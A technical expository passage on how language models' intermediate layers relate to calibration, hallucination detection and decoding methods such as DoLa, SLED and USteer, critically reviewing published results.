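A model's confidence can keep changing after its answers have settled. To follow this, researchers treat each layer's reading as if it were the final output and compute its expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

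Joshi and colleagues used the logit lens to track accuracy and calibration error across layers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In Phi-2, which has 32 layers, accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off at about layer 26. Calibration error kept rising until about layer 28, then fell towards the output. The model therefore became overconfident and then less so, while its accuracy barely changed. They call this final fall in calibration error a confidence correction phase, and found similar trends in Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The phase was clearest on tests of knowledge. On reasoning tasks, accuracy kept rising gradually, so they couldn't easily separate better calibration from better answers.

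Entropy neurons could produce such a correction. Joshi and colleagues tested the role of the directions that barely affect the unembedding's output by rebuilding the unembedding without the weakest 5%, 10% or 15% of its directions. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the calibration error rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. But this test can't rule out entropy neurons, because a vector along a deleted direction still lengthens the residual stream before the final normalisation.

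The researchers also looked for a direction in the stream that controls calibration. They took the steps that the last three layers make, scaled each to length 1 and averaged them:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{l=29}^{31}\frac{r_l - r_{l-1}}{\lVert r_l - r_{l-1}\rVert}$$

Adding a small multiple of $\hat c$ to Phi-2's residual stream lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It did not carry over to Mistral or Llama 2. Since $\hat c$ is the average of what the last layers already do, adding it earlier should move a reading towards the better-calibrated final output. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate direction for calibration.

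The overshoot may not be universal either. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that calibration in English improved steadily with depth, with no temporary worsening. In many other languages, calibration was best before the final layer, from layer 24 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 in Aya (both have 32 layers), and worsened towards the output. The paper suggests that the final layers specialise in English and that this harms calibration in other languages.

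*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) also found the late correction when models judged whether news articles were real or fake. Calibration error rose and then fell in all nine combinations of three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three datasets. The models had to answer "A" or "B", but in the middle layers the top token was often an ordinary word.

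The calibration error depends on whether confidence is measured over the whole vocabulary or only over the answer options. Suppose a middle-layer reading gives "the" a probability of 0.30, "A" 0.02 and "B" 0.01. Over the whole vocabulary, this counts as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.30. If we consider only the two options and rescale, the answer is "A" with a confidence of 0.67, which may well be right. An early-layer calibration error based on the whole vocabulary is therefore a poor measure of the model's judgement of the article. At the final layer, the two methods agreed to within about 0.05 on the study's main results.

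The choice may also affect comparisons with Joshi and colleagues. Like the news study, they define a prediction as the top token in the whole vocabulary. But they report accuracy close to 25% in early layers, the rate expected from guessing among four letters, while the news study found early accuracy close to zero. Joshi and colleagues may therefore have considered only the answer letters, at least when scoring accuracy.

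Singh and colleagues then used versions of the articles that imitated other publications. Fake news imitated CNN or The New York Times, and real news imitated the National Enquirer or The Sun. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, and the calibration error rose by 0.23 to 0.35. With the most damaging set of rewrites, all nine combinations did worse than guessing.

Llama-3-8B had an accuracy of 0.869 and a calibration error of 0.016 on the original articles in the LUN dataset, so its average confidence must have been close to 0.87. Across the rewritten versions, accuracy averaged 0.49 and calibration error averaged 0.335. If all of that error was overconfidence, average confidence was still about 0.82. The paper puts confidence in the upper layers at about 0.95 on these articles, so the final layers may have lowered it, but not nearly enough.

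In a separate test, neutral rewrites raised the calibration error by at most 0.10, while sensational or emotional ones raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, so the difference may partly reflect how that model writes sensational text. Either way, the late correction seems to be a learned adjustment suited to familiar text, since it did not adjust enough when the answers became less accurate.

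## Can layer readings detect a hallucination?

The depth at which an answer settles is a weak sign that it is wrong. But the readings from all the layers contain far more information, and a classifier trained on labelled answers might find a pattern in them. Several research groups have built hallucination detectors this way. The detectors' published scores are high, though it isn't always clear what they respond to.

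### What AUROC measures

A detector gives every answer a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which to flag an answer as a likely hallucination. A low threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more right answers. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of right answers wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under that curve is AUROC, introduced earlier as the chance of ranking a random right and a random wrong answer correctly. Ties count half:

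$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{right}})$$

Suppose three hallucinations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three correct answers score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If we pair each hallucination with each correct answer, the hallucination has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.78. It would be 1 if every hallucination scored higher than every correct answer.

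A detector's usefulness depends on how common hallucinations are, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.9, and its scores for hallucinations and for correct answers form two equally wide bell curves. At the threshold that catches 80% of hallucinations, it also flags about 17% of correct answers. If half of all answers are hallucinations, 83% of the flagged answers are hallucinations. If only one answer in twenty is a hallucination, that falls to 20%.

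### How TriLens works

TriLens, the detector that Yang and colleagues built from isolated readings, works as follows:

1. Run the language model once on a question together with a finished answer.
2. At every layer, take the attention block's contribution, the feed-forward block's contribution and the residual stream.
3. Apply the logit lens to each of the three vectors, and compute the entropy of each reading.
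4. Discard the readings and keep the entropies, which gives three numbers per layer, or 96 for a model with 32 layers.
5. Train a small neural network on labelled examples to predict from these numbers whether the answer is a hallucination.

Yang and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on four question-answering benchmarks. They took 10,000 examples from each benchmark, half of them labelled as hallucinations, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. The table shows the AUROC of TriLens, followed in brackets by that of an earlier detector, ICR Probe.

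| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.928 (0.844) | 0.927 (0.814) | 0.943 (0.841) | 0.911 (0.800) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.905 (0.808) | 0.906 (0.738) | 0.924 (0.787) | 0.810 (0.775) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.914 (0.767) | 0.917 (0.757) | 0.943 (0.791) | 0.886 (0.740) |

TriLens beat ICR Probe in all twelve cells, by 12.1 points on average (one point is 0.01). In eleven of them, it had the best score of the seven methods tested. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA, a classifier trained directly on the model's internal vectors, reached 0.830.

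The detector also performed well when Yang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on another. Its average AUROC across the twelve train-test pairings was 0.848, compared with 0.738 for ICR Probe and 0.678 for SAPLMA. This suggests that it learned more than the quirks of a single benchmark, although all four benchmarks use short-answer questions.

The size of the advantage is less certain than the table suggests. In a later comparison in the same paper, with the same type of classifier, TriLens averages 0.869 instead of 0.909, which would cut its lead over ICR Probe to about 8 points. On Gemma, all four ICR Probe scores match the originally published ones to four decimal places, although Yang and colleagues say they ran every baseline themselves and used SQuAD2.0 where the original study used SQuAD. A rerun on different examples would be very unlikely to produce identical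 scores, so the two detectors may not have been given the same test.

### What ICR Probe measures

ICR Probe doesn't use the vocabulary at all. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, wanted to know whether attention or the feed-forward block was mainly responsible for each layer's change to the stream. For a token $i$ at layer $l$, they calculate the score like this:

1. Average the attention scores over all heads and apply softmax, which gives a distribution $A$ over the tokens in the text.
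2. Take the layer's whole contribution $\Delta r_i = r_{l,i} - r_{l-1,i}$ and measure how far it points towards each token's stream. Softmax turns these values into another distribution, $B$.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $A$ and $B$ over the 20 tokens with the most attention.

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{\Delta r_i \cdot r_{l,j}}{\lVert r_{l,i}\rVert}\right), \qquad \mathrm{ICR}_{l,i} = \mathrm{JSD}(B, A)$$

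A low score means that the stream moved towards the tokens that the heads attended to, and Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that attention drove the change. They interpret a high score as a sign that the feed-forward block dominated. Averaging the scores over the answer's tokens gives the classifier one number per layer.

The interpretation is shaky because each attention head multiplies what it collects by a learned matrix before adding it to the residual stream, so a change made entirely by attention doesn't have to point towards the tokens attended to. The ICR ("information contribution to residual stream") score can still predict hallucinations even if it doesn't measure what its name suggests.

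One of Zhang and colleagues' tests supports this doubt. They replaced the attention distribution $A$ with a uniform one, so that the score measured only how concentrated $B$ was. On Gemma, the average AUROC fell only from 0.825 to 0.783. Most of the detector's performance therefore came from how spread out the layer's change was over the tokens, and comparing that change with attention added relatively little.

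### Is conflict the signal?

TriLens allows a more direct test of conflict. Yang and colleagues expected attention and feed-forward blocks to favour different tokens during a hallucination, so they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two blocks' readings at every layer and gave it to the classifier as an extra feature. These are the average scores over the twelve combinations of model and benchmark:

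| Features given to the classifier | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entropies | 0.8681 |
| Residual stream and attention entropies | 0.8970 |
| Residual stream and feed-forward entropies | 0.8928 |
| All three entropies | 0.9095 |
| All three entropies and the divergence between blocks | 0.9109 |

The explicit measure of disagreement added only 0.001 on average and at most 0.006 in any cell. The residual stream entropies, which come from the ordinary logit lens, accounted for about two thirds of TriLens's lead over ICR Probe. Reading the blocks separately added another 4 points.

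Disagreement between layers added equally little. Yang and colleagues measured the divergence between each layer's reading and the final one, a quantity taken from the text-generation method DoLa. Alone, the divergences averaged 0.844 over the four benchmarks, compared with 0.915 for the entropies. Adding them to the entropies raised the average by less than 0.001. The divergences did worst on HaluEval, where the intermediate readings had already converged on the final prediction whether the answer was right or wrong.

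This is fairly strong evidence that these measures of disagreement add nothing to the entropies. It is weaker evidence that conflict is irrelevant, because the entropies can reveal conflict indirectly. Suppose one block contributes (6, 0, 0) to the logits of A, B and C, and another contributes (0, 6, 0). Each contribution has an entropy of 0.05 bits, but their sum has an entropy of 1.01 bits. If both blocks contribute (6, 0, 0), the entropy of the sum is almost zero. A classifier can therefore detect conflict when two contributions have low entropy but their sum has high entropy.

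The divergence between blocks is also a crude measure, because reading each block in isolation ignores the length of its output vector, so a tiny contribution can look like a major disagreement. A better test would give the classifier each block's share of the logit margin between the answer and its closest alternative, which includes the direction and size of the conflict. Yang and colleagues also don't report how well the divergence alone predicts hallucinations.

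### Answers the model didn't write

Detecting a hallucination should mean recognising when a model is producing something false, but in step 1 of TriLens the model reads an existing answer. For HaluEval and SQuAD2.0, Yang and colleagues took the labels from the datasets. For HotpotQA and TriviaQA, they mention only a fixed preprocessing procedure, so it isn't clear whether the tested models wrote any of those answers.

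A model may respond differently to a false answer in its input than to one it is about to produce itself. If the model would have given the right answer, the supplied text contradicts it, and this alone could raise the entropies. Yang and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward blocks retrieve the true answer while the text forces the wrong one. This explanation fits supplied errors better than spontaneous ones, since a model that makes a mistake because it lacks the fact has no true answer to retrieve.

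SQuAD2.0 includes questions that the accompanying passage can't answer, and its labels mark which questions those are. A detector trained on these labels may learn to recognise unanswerable questions, which is useful but different from recognising false answers.

The best-performing layers also suggest that the detector responds partly to the text itself. When Yang and colleagues used the residual stream's entropy at a single layer, the best layer for Gemma was layer 1 on HaluEval and layer 2 on SQuAD2.0 (of 42, counting from 0), with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75. Logit-lens readings are rarely meaningful that early, so differences in entropy there are more likely to come from the input's wording, length or format than from uncertainty about the answer.

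However, the detector is picking up more than improbable wording. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, scored only 0.53 to 0.65 on these two benchmarks. To separate the possible causes, researchers could train a detector on supplied answers and test it on answers the model generated, then do the reverse.

### Predicting whether a model's own answer is right

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, did use answers that the models had generated. They asked six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA and MMLU. For TriviaQA, they labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answers, and used GPT-4o to judge those that didn't match exactly. From the reading at every layer, they then took:

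- the entropy
- the rank of the token that the model actually produced
- the negative log-probability of that token
- whether the token belonged to the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of at least 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned to predict from these features whether an answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens on the three models where Liu and colleagues tried both.

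Three of the models and one dataset also appear in the TriLens study, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model, on TriviaQA | TriLens | Liu and colleagues, on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.911 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.886 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.810 | 0.826 |

On Gemma and Llama, the scores are 10 to 16 points lower for the models' own answers than for supplied answers. We would expect this if supplied answers make detection easier, but there is no such drop on Qwen. The studies also differ in their features, classifiers, examples and proportions of wrong answers, so we can't determine the cause from the table.

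The final layer's entropy and log-probability were the most important features in all six models, and features from roughly the last five layers mattered more than earlier ones. But in every model, a classifier that used all layers except the last outperformed one that used only the last. This may be because the intermediate layers contain information that the output lacks, but the first classifier also had many more features, including those of the second-to-last layer, which are often close to the output. The paper's formula for the lens also omits the final normalisation. If the code does too, the entropies partly measure the magnitude of the residual stream vector.

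Asking a model how confident it was worked poorly for most models but not all. Llama-3-8B's stated confidence in its TriviaQA answers had an AUROC of 0.783, almost as good as the 0.790 from the lens features. For the two Llama 2 models, stated confidence was close to guessing, with AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.54.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much each feed-forward block changes the reading, using the divergence between the readings just before and just after the block. This measure scored 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only 0.54 to 0.56 on MMLU. A large change can mean that a block retrieved the answer or overrode an earlier one, so there is little reason to expect the same pattern across tasks.

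### Correct, incorrect and irrelevant context

All of those classifiers worked on questions without supporting text. In a separate experiment on TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues gave the models a correct, incorrect or irrelevant passage along with each question. To make the incorrect passages, they had GPT-4o replace the right answer with a plausible wrong one. Llama-3-8B answered 71% of the questions correctly with no passage, 89% with a correct one, 36% with an incorrect one and 58% with an irrelevant one.

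They scored each passage $C$ for a question $Q$ by

$$\Psi(Q,C) = \mathrm{ECS}(Q,C) - \lambda\,\mathrm{PKS}(Q,C)$$

ECS is the similarity between the answer's final vectors and the parts of the passage that received the most attention. PKS measures how much feed-forward blocks change the reading, and $\lambda$ puts the two on the same scale. A high score is meant to show that the model relied on the passage rather than on what it learned in training.

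On average across four models, the correct passage scored higher than the incorrect one for 79% of questions and higher than the irrelevant one for 84%. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the rating was higher for the correct passage than for the incorrect one only about 20% of the time. However, this count treats ties as failures, such as when a model answers "95" for both passages.

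The models' internal scores still differed even though the models usually adopted the false answer. But the experiment always compared two passages for the same question. In practice there is often only one passage, so there is no second score to compare when deciding whether to trust it.

### Counting the layers that agree

A simpler approach is to count how many layers agree with the final answer. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, define internal consistency as

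$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\mathbb{1}\{\hat y_l = \hat y_L\}$$

where $\hat y_l$ is the answer that the logit lens favours at layer $l$, and the indicator is 1 if it matches the final answer and 0 otherwise. They used only true-or-false questions and compared only those two answers. Counting agreement over the whole vocabulary would cause trouble, since Singh and colleagues found that the top token in middle layers is often an ordinary word.

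The lens needed a correction even when there were only two possible answers. On one logic test, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question. Xie and colleagues therefore adjusted each layer so that it predicted each answer equally often. This adjustment makes sense only if the two answers are about equally common.

They applied the score to chains of reasoning that the models wrote before answering. One question gave a list of invented rules and asked whether Polly, a "jompus", is amenable. A correct chain that followed the rules had a consistency of 0.875. Another chain, which included a rule that wasn't on the list and reached the wrong answer, had a consistency of 0.656. Wrong answers also had lower consistency on average.

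To test whether this helps in practice, Xie and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question and combined their answers by voting. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models, four datasets and two prompt styles.

| How the votes count | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equally | 74.4% |
| Weighted by the gap between the top two output probabilities | 75.0% |
| Weighted by internal consistency | 75.3% |
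| Weighted by internal consistency, with learned weights for each layer | 76.6% |

Without learned weights, internal consistency was only 0.3 percentage points better than the gap in output probabilities, though the paper claims a consistent advantage. With one style of prompt, the output gap did slightly better in three of the four models. The learned weights made more difference but required 500 labelled examples, although weights learned on one dataset worked almost as well on the others.

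Noise in early layers may explain why weighting helps. Suppose a model with 32 layers settles on an answer at layer 20, and the lens picks "True" or "False" at random before that. The twelve layers from 20 to 31 agree with the output, and so do about half of the nineteen earlier ones, which gives an average consistency of 0.69. If the model settles two layers later, the average is 0.66. The random early readings can easily hide this difference, because they move the score by about 0.07 in either direction. Giving the early layers less weight removes much of this noise.

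Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, extended the idea to tool calls, in which a model writes a command for another program. They decoded a full string from every layer and measured each string's similarity to the final command. A classifier then combined these similarities with the probability of the command. Comparing strings worked better than their earlier attempts to compare the layers' probability distributions.

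In a test of tool calling, a correct call earned 1 point, doing nothing earned 0, and an incorrect call lost an amount that depended on the risk. If a mistake loses 9 points, the program should make the call only when it is more than 90% likely to be correct. Averaged over all levels of risk, Llama-3-8B earned 0.144 points per request with a random forest, compared with 0.110 and 0.118 for two methods that only recalibrate the output probability. When a mistake lost 9 points, the random forest earned 0.024 points per request, compared with 0 for never making a call. Calibration error was about the same for all three methods, so the layers mainly helped to separate correct calls from incorrect ones. The random forest's advantage disappeared for tools missing from the training data.

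### Confident errors

A detector based on entropy can catch an error only if the model shows some uncertainty when making it. Yang and colleagues assume that this is often the case, but they don't report separate results for answers that the model gives with high confidence. A detector would be most useful for confident errors, since the output gives little warning of them. The study of confident mistakes described in the previous section found that their layer-by-layer paths largely overlapped with those of right answers.

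A classifier trained to predict correctness may track the consistency of a model's answers more closely than their accuracy. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) describes a confidence probe placed in the middle of Qwen3.5-9B. On medical multiple-choice questions, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.76 with the model's accuracy and 0.88 with the consistency of its outputs. Such a probe, like repeated sampling, would tend to give high confidence to a mistake that the model makes every time.

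As with commitment depth, a fairer test would match right and wrong answers by output confidence. Any AUROC above 0.5 would then have to come from information that output confidence doesn't provide.

### Compared with output entropy and repeated sampling

Zhang and colleagues compared ICR Probe with methods that use only the output, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups them by meaning. The table gives averages over the same three models that Yang and colleagues used, on HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

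| Method | Average AUROC | Answers sampled | Labelled training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | One | No |
| Entropy of the output, adjusted for length | 0.678 | Several | No |
| Semantic entropy | 0.744 | Several | No |
| ICR Probe | 0.788 | One | Yes |

On TriviaQA, where the model has to rely on its own knowledge, ICR Probe was only about one point better than semantic entropy. Its advantage also depends on training data that resembles the test data. With Llama-3-8B, a probe trained on SQuAD and tested on TriviaQA scored 0.566, while semantic entropy, which needs no training, scored 0.721.

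Output entropy may be a stronger baseline than this table suggests. In the TriLens study, the best single layer for both Llama and Qwen on HotpotQA and TriviaQA was the last one, where the reading is the model's output distribution. Its entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86, 3 to 24 points better than the study's baseline for output entropy. Since both measure uncertainty in the output, it probably matters a great deal which tokens are used and how they are combined. The complete TriLens detector was still 5 to 16 points better than that single layer.

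Lens-based detectors need only one run, unlike repeated sampling, and the classifier adds almost no computation. But each reading requires multiplying by the full unembedding. For Llama-3-8B, that is about half a billion multiplications, so TriLens's 96 readings need roughly 50 billion for each token it scores, compared with about 8 billion for the model's ordinary computation. Scoring every token of an answer therefore takes about as much arithmetic as generating six more answers of the same length, although the readings can run in parallel, whereas a model generates text one token at a time. Reading fewer layers or tokens would reduce the arithmetic. These detectors also need access to the model's internal vectors, which companies that offer models only through an online service don't usually provide.

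## Can acting on the layers reduce hallucination?

A detector can only flag a hallucination, but the layer readings it uses are available before the model picks its next token. Several groups have therefore tried to use them to change the answer. Some methods recompute the output distribution from several layers' readings, while others change the residual stream as the model runs.

### Contrasting two layers

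Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, started from the idea that early layers supply grammar and common associations, while later layers add facts. Their method, Decoding by Contrasting Layers, favours plausible tokens that gained most in the later layers. For each new token, it does the following:

1. Compute the final distribution $q_L$ and the logit-lens readings at a set of earlier candidate layers.
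2. Choose the candidate layer $M$ whose reading has the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from $q_L$.
3. Discard every token whose final probability is less than $\alpha$ times that of the top token, with $\alpha = 0.1$.
4. Divide each remaining token's final probability by its probability at layer $M$, then rescale the results to add up to one.

$$\hat p(x) \propto \frac{q_L(x)}{q_M(x)} \quad \text{if } q_L(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_L(w), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

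Dividing probabilities means subtracting log-probabilities, so the new logit margin between two tokens is their final margin minus their margin at layer $M$. If the normalisation scale is held fixed, this difference is what the layers after $M$ contributed. DoLa therefore removes any support a token already had by layer $M$.

Acting on the layers can help or hurt, as two examples with invented probabilities illustrate. The first is about the capital of Washington State, an example from Chuang and colleagues, and the second is about the capital of France.

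| Token | Probability at layer M | Final probability | Ratio | Probability under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.135 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8.00 | 0.865 |
| Paris | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.158 |
| Lyon | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 0.842 |

Seattle, the better-known city, was likely all along, while Olympia's probability rose eightfold, so DoLa switches to Olympia, the right answer. In the second example, the model had already settled on Paris at layer $M$. The later layers raised Lyon's probability a little, so DoLa switches to Lyon even though Paris is eight times as likely in the output. If late layers suppress a right answer, as the letter-counting study claimed, DoLa would amplify the suppression.

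Chuang and colleagues knew about this problem, which is one reason for the cut-off in step 3. If Lyon had finished at 0.07, it would have fallen below the threshold of 0.08, and Paris would have kept its place. But the cut-off also affects confidence, because a token with a probability of 0.5 rises to 1 if every rival is below 0.05, however many there are.

The original tests of DoLa used four of Meta's open LLaMA models, released in early 2023, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA's open questions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. It added 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the three larger models gained 1 to 3 points and the smallest lost 0.3.

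Early results suggested that the method was sensitive to the choice of layers and model. It worked best on TruthfulQA with candidate layers near the top of the network and on the reasoning tasks with layers near the bottom, so Chuang and colleagues needed validation questions to choose between them. Picking the layer at random did worse than ordinary decoding, and contrasting layers did not make a small GPT-2 model more factual.

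### DoLa on newer models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models from seven families, after correcting a scoring error. The original study had added up the contrast scores of an answer's tokens without turning them back into probabilities, which can reward or penalise an answer for its length. On LLaMA 7B, the correction cut DoLa's gain from 23 points to 11 on one TruthfulQA measure, the share of probability given to true answers.

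The table shows how often each model gave the single right option the highest score.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% |

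Only the original LLaMA and Pythia improved, and Pythia got worse on FACTOR, a second test of factual accuracy. These are the best results from a search over candidate layers and cut-offs, so the comparison is biased in DoLa's favor.

Da Silva and colleagues attribute the unchanged scores to DoLa's assumption that facts emerge gradually. In their plots of the readings on TruthfulQA, the tokens of right and wrong answers both had low probabilities until the same layer, where both rose sharply. They conclude that a contrast with earlier layers is relatively uninformative. The plots don't quite establish this, because DoLa depends on ratios. If an early reading gave Seattle a probability of 0.0001 and Olympia 0.00001, both would look like zero on a plot, yet the contrast would add 2.3 to Olympia's margin. The unchanged scores are therefore stronger evidence against DoLa than the proposed explanation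 is.

*PruneCD* (2025) suggests another reason for them. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa often chose the earliest layer it could, and the readings it used had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the output. If these figures are in nats, a flat distribution over the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76. Dividing by a flat distribution leaves every ratio unchanged, so DoLa becomes ordinary decoding with a cut-off. Step 2 makes this more likely because a flat reading differs greatly from a peaked output. Leaving out the final normalisation could also produce such flat readings, because early streams are short.

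*PruneCD* instead gets its weaker prediction by removing a few layers and running the rest, so that the last layers can still sharpen it. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) still reads the weaker prediction from an early layer, but uses attention to choose which one. Neither approach helps if the contrast is the wrong correction. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026), DoLa gave inconsistent results on models that take sound as input and was sometimes worse than greedy decoding, which always picks the top token. Contrasting against a prediction made from altered audio generally helped more.

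### SLED: using every layer

Jianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced SLED (Self Logits Evolution Decoding) in 2024 to avoid relying on a single early layer. SLED compares the final logits with those from each earlier layer and uses the differences to estimate which tokens the model's internal knowledge supports. It combines the layers' estimates into one weighted distribution, $p^{\text{latent}}$, and moves the final logits a step towards it:

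$$L_i \leftarrow L_i + \eta\,\big(p^{\text{latent}}_i - q_L(i)\big)$$

The bracketed term is the direction that most quickly reduces the KL divergence from the estimate to the output. The rate $\eta$ sets the step size, and a second setting limits how many top-ranked tokens the method considers.

For example, say the output gives Vancouver a probability of 0.6 and Victoria 0.4 as the capital of British Columbia, while the layers' combined estimate is 0.3 for Vancouver and 0.7 for Victoria. With a rate of 2, Vancouver's logit falls by 0.6 and Victoria's rises by 0.6, which gives Victoria a probability of 0.69. With a rate of 0.5, Vancouver stays ahead at 0.53. The original output still influences the result, and the choice of rate can change which answer is more likely.

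*Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a Google Research post, explains SLED with a shopping problem in which six toys cost 10 tokens each, with a 10% discount. After "6 x 10", the model tends to write "=", but many intermediate layers predict "x", which leads to the correct calculation, 6 x 10 x 0.9. DoLa would lower the score of "x" because earlier layers support it. If SLED works as the post describes, the two methods can have opposite effects on the same prediction.

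The post reports better accuracy on newer models, including Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral, with gains of up to 16% on two difficult datasets. It also reports that decoding takes only about 4% longer than with DoLa. These are the developers' own figures, and the 16% is their best result. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025), a paper from outside that team, describes upgrading SLED for newer models with the original team's help, then searching for a separate rate and number of tokens for each model.

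The same paper describes a case that neither method solved. When asked whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics, the model answered that the games are for athletes with disabilities, but that he couldn't take part. It either didn't retrieve the fact that Blue has a disability or didn't use it. If none of the layers' readings contains that fact, reweighting them can't supply it.

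*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) also uses the whole sequence of layers, but fits a straight line to each token's logits across them and adjusts the prediction according to the trend. The paper reports gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K.

### Steering towards confidence

USteer changes the residual stream itself. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, base it on this confidence score:

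$$g(z) = \frac{(u_{\hat c}\cdot z)^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

Here $z$ is a layer's stream after final normalisation, $\hat c$ is the top token of its logit-lens reading, and $u_{\hat c}$ is that token's row of the unembedding. The score is high when the stream points towards the leading token's direction. (The paper calls it a squared cosine similarity, which is correct apart from a constant factor, the squared length of $u_{\hat c}$.)

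At each chosen layer, the method works like this:

1. Read the stream $r_l$ with the logit lens and find the leading token.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to $r_l$, working back through the normalisation.
3. Take one step of length $\alpha$ in that direction, then pass the changed stream to the next layer.

$$r_l \leftarrow r_l + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert}$$

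The gradient is at right angles to the stream, so the step turns the stream towards the token that leads at the intermediate layer. Strengthening that token can change a greedy answer because it isn't always the one the model would finally choose, and because later layers and positions respond to the changed stream. USteer makes a token that leads early more likely to stay in the lead, whereas DoLa lowers its score.

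Liu and colleagues steered only a few late layers, such as the three before the final layer in a 16-layer Llama model. The models reasoned step by step before answering. Each cell shows accuracy with greedy decoding, then with USteer.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9 → 54.1 | 58.5 → 63.3 | 34.2 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 77.7 → 79.2 | 68.6 → 70.7 | 79.9 → 81.0 | 54.7 → 55.1 |
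| Qwen-2.5-14B | 84.4 → 85.3 | 72.5 → 75.6 | 91.5 → 91.7 | 75.2 → 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 86.5 → 86.9 | 78.6 → 79.0 | 94.5 → 95.0 | 77.2 → 77.2 |

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 cells and stayed the same in the other. Some gains are tiny. The largest model's gain on StrategyQA is one question out of 229. On the three smaller models, DoLa raised accuracy in seven of twelve comparisons and lowered it in four, with changes from −6.3 to +2.2 points.

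Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence intervals under greedy decoding are too wide to establish significance. Those intervals treat each method separately, and comparing the methods question by question would be more sensitive. When they sampled answers instead, with five runs at each of four temperatures, the small Llama model gained 2.0 to 3.3 points on CommonsenseQA. Random variation in the sampled answers is therefore an unlikely cause of the gain, but every run used the same questions, so the gain could still depend on that set of questions.

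Another concern is that the strength of the step was tuned separately for each dataset. The CommonsenseQA and AQuA results come from those datasets' official validation questions, so the gains are inflated if the tuning used the same questions. Reassuringly, a wide range of strengths beat ordinary decoding on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K with the Llama model.

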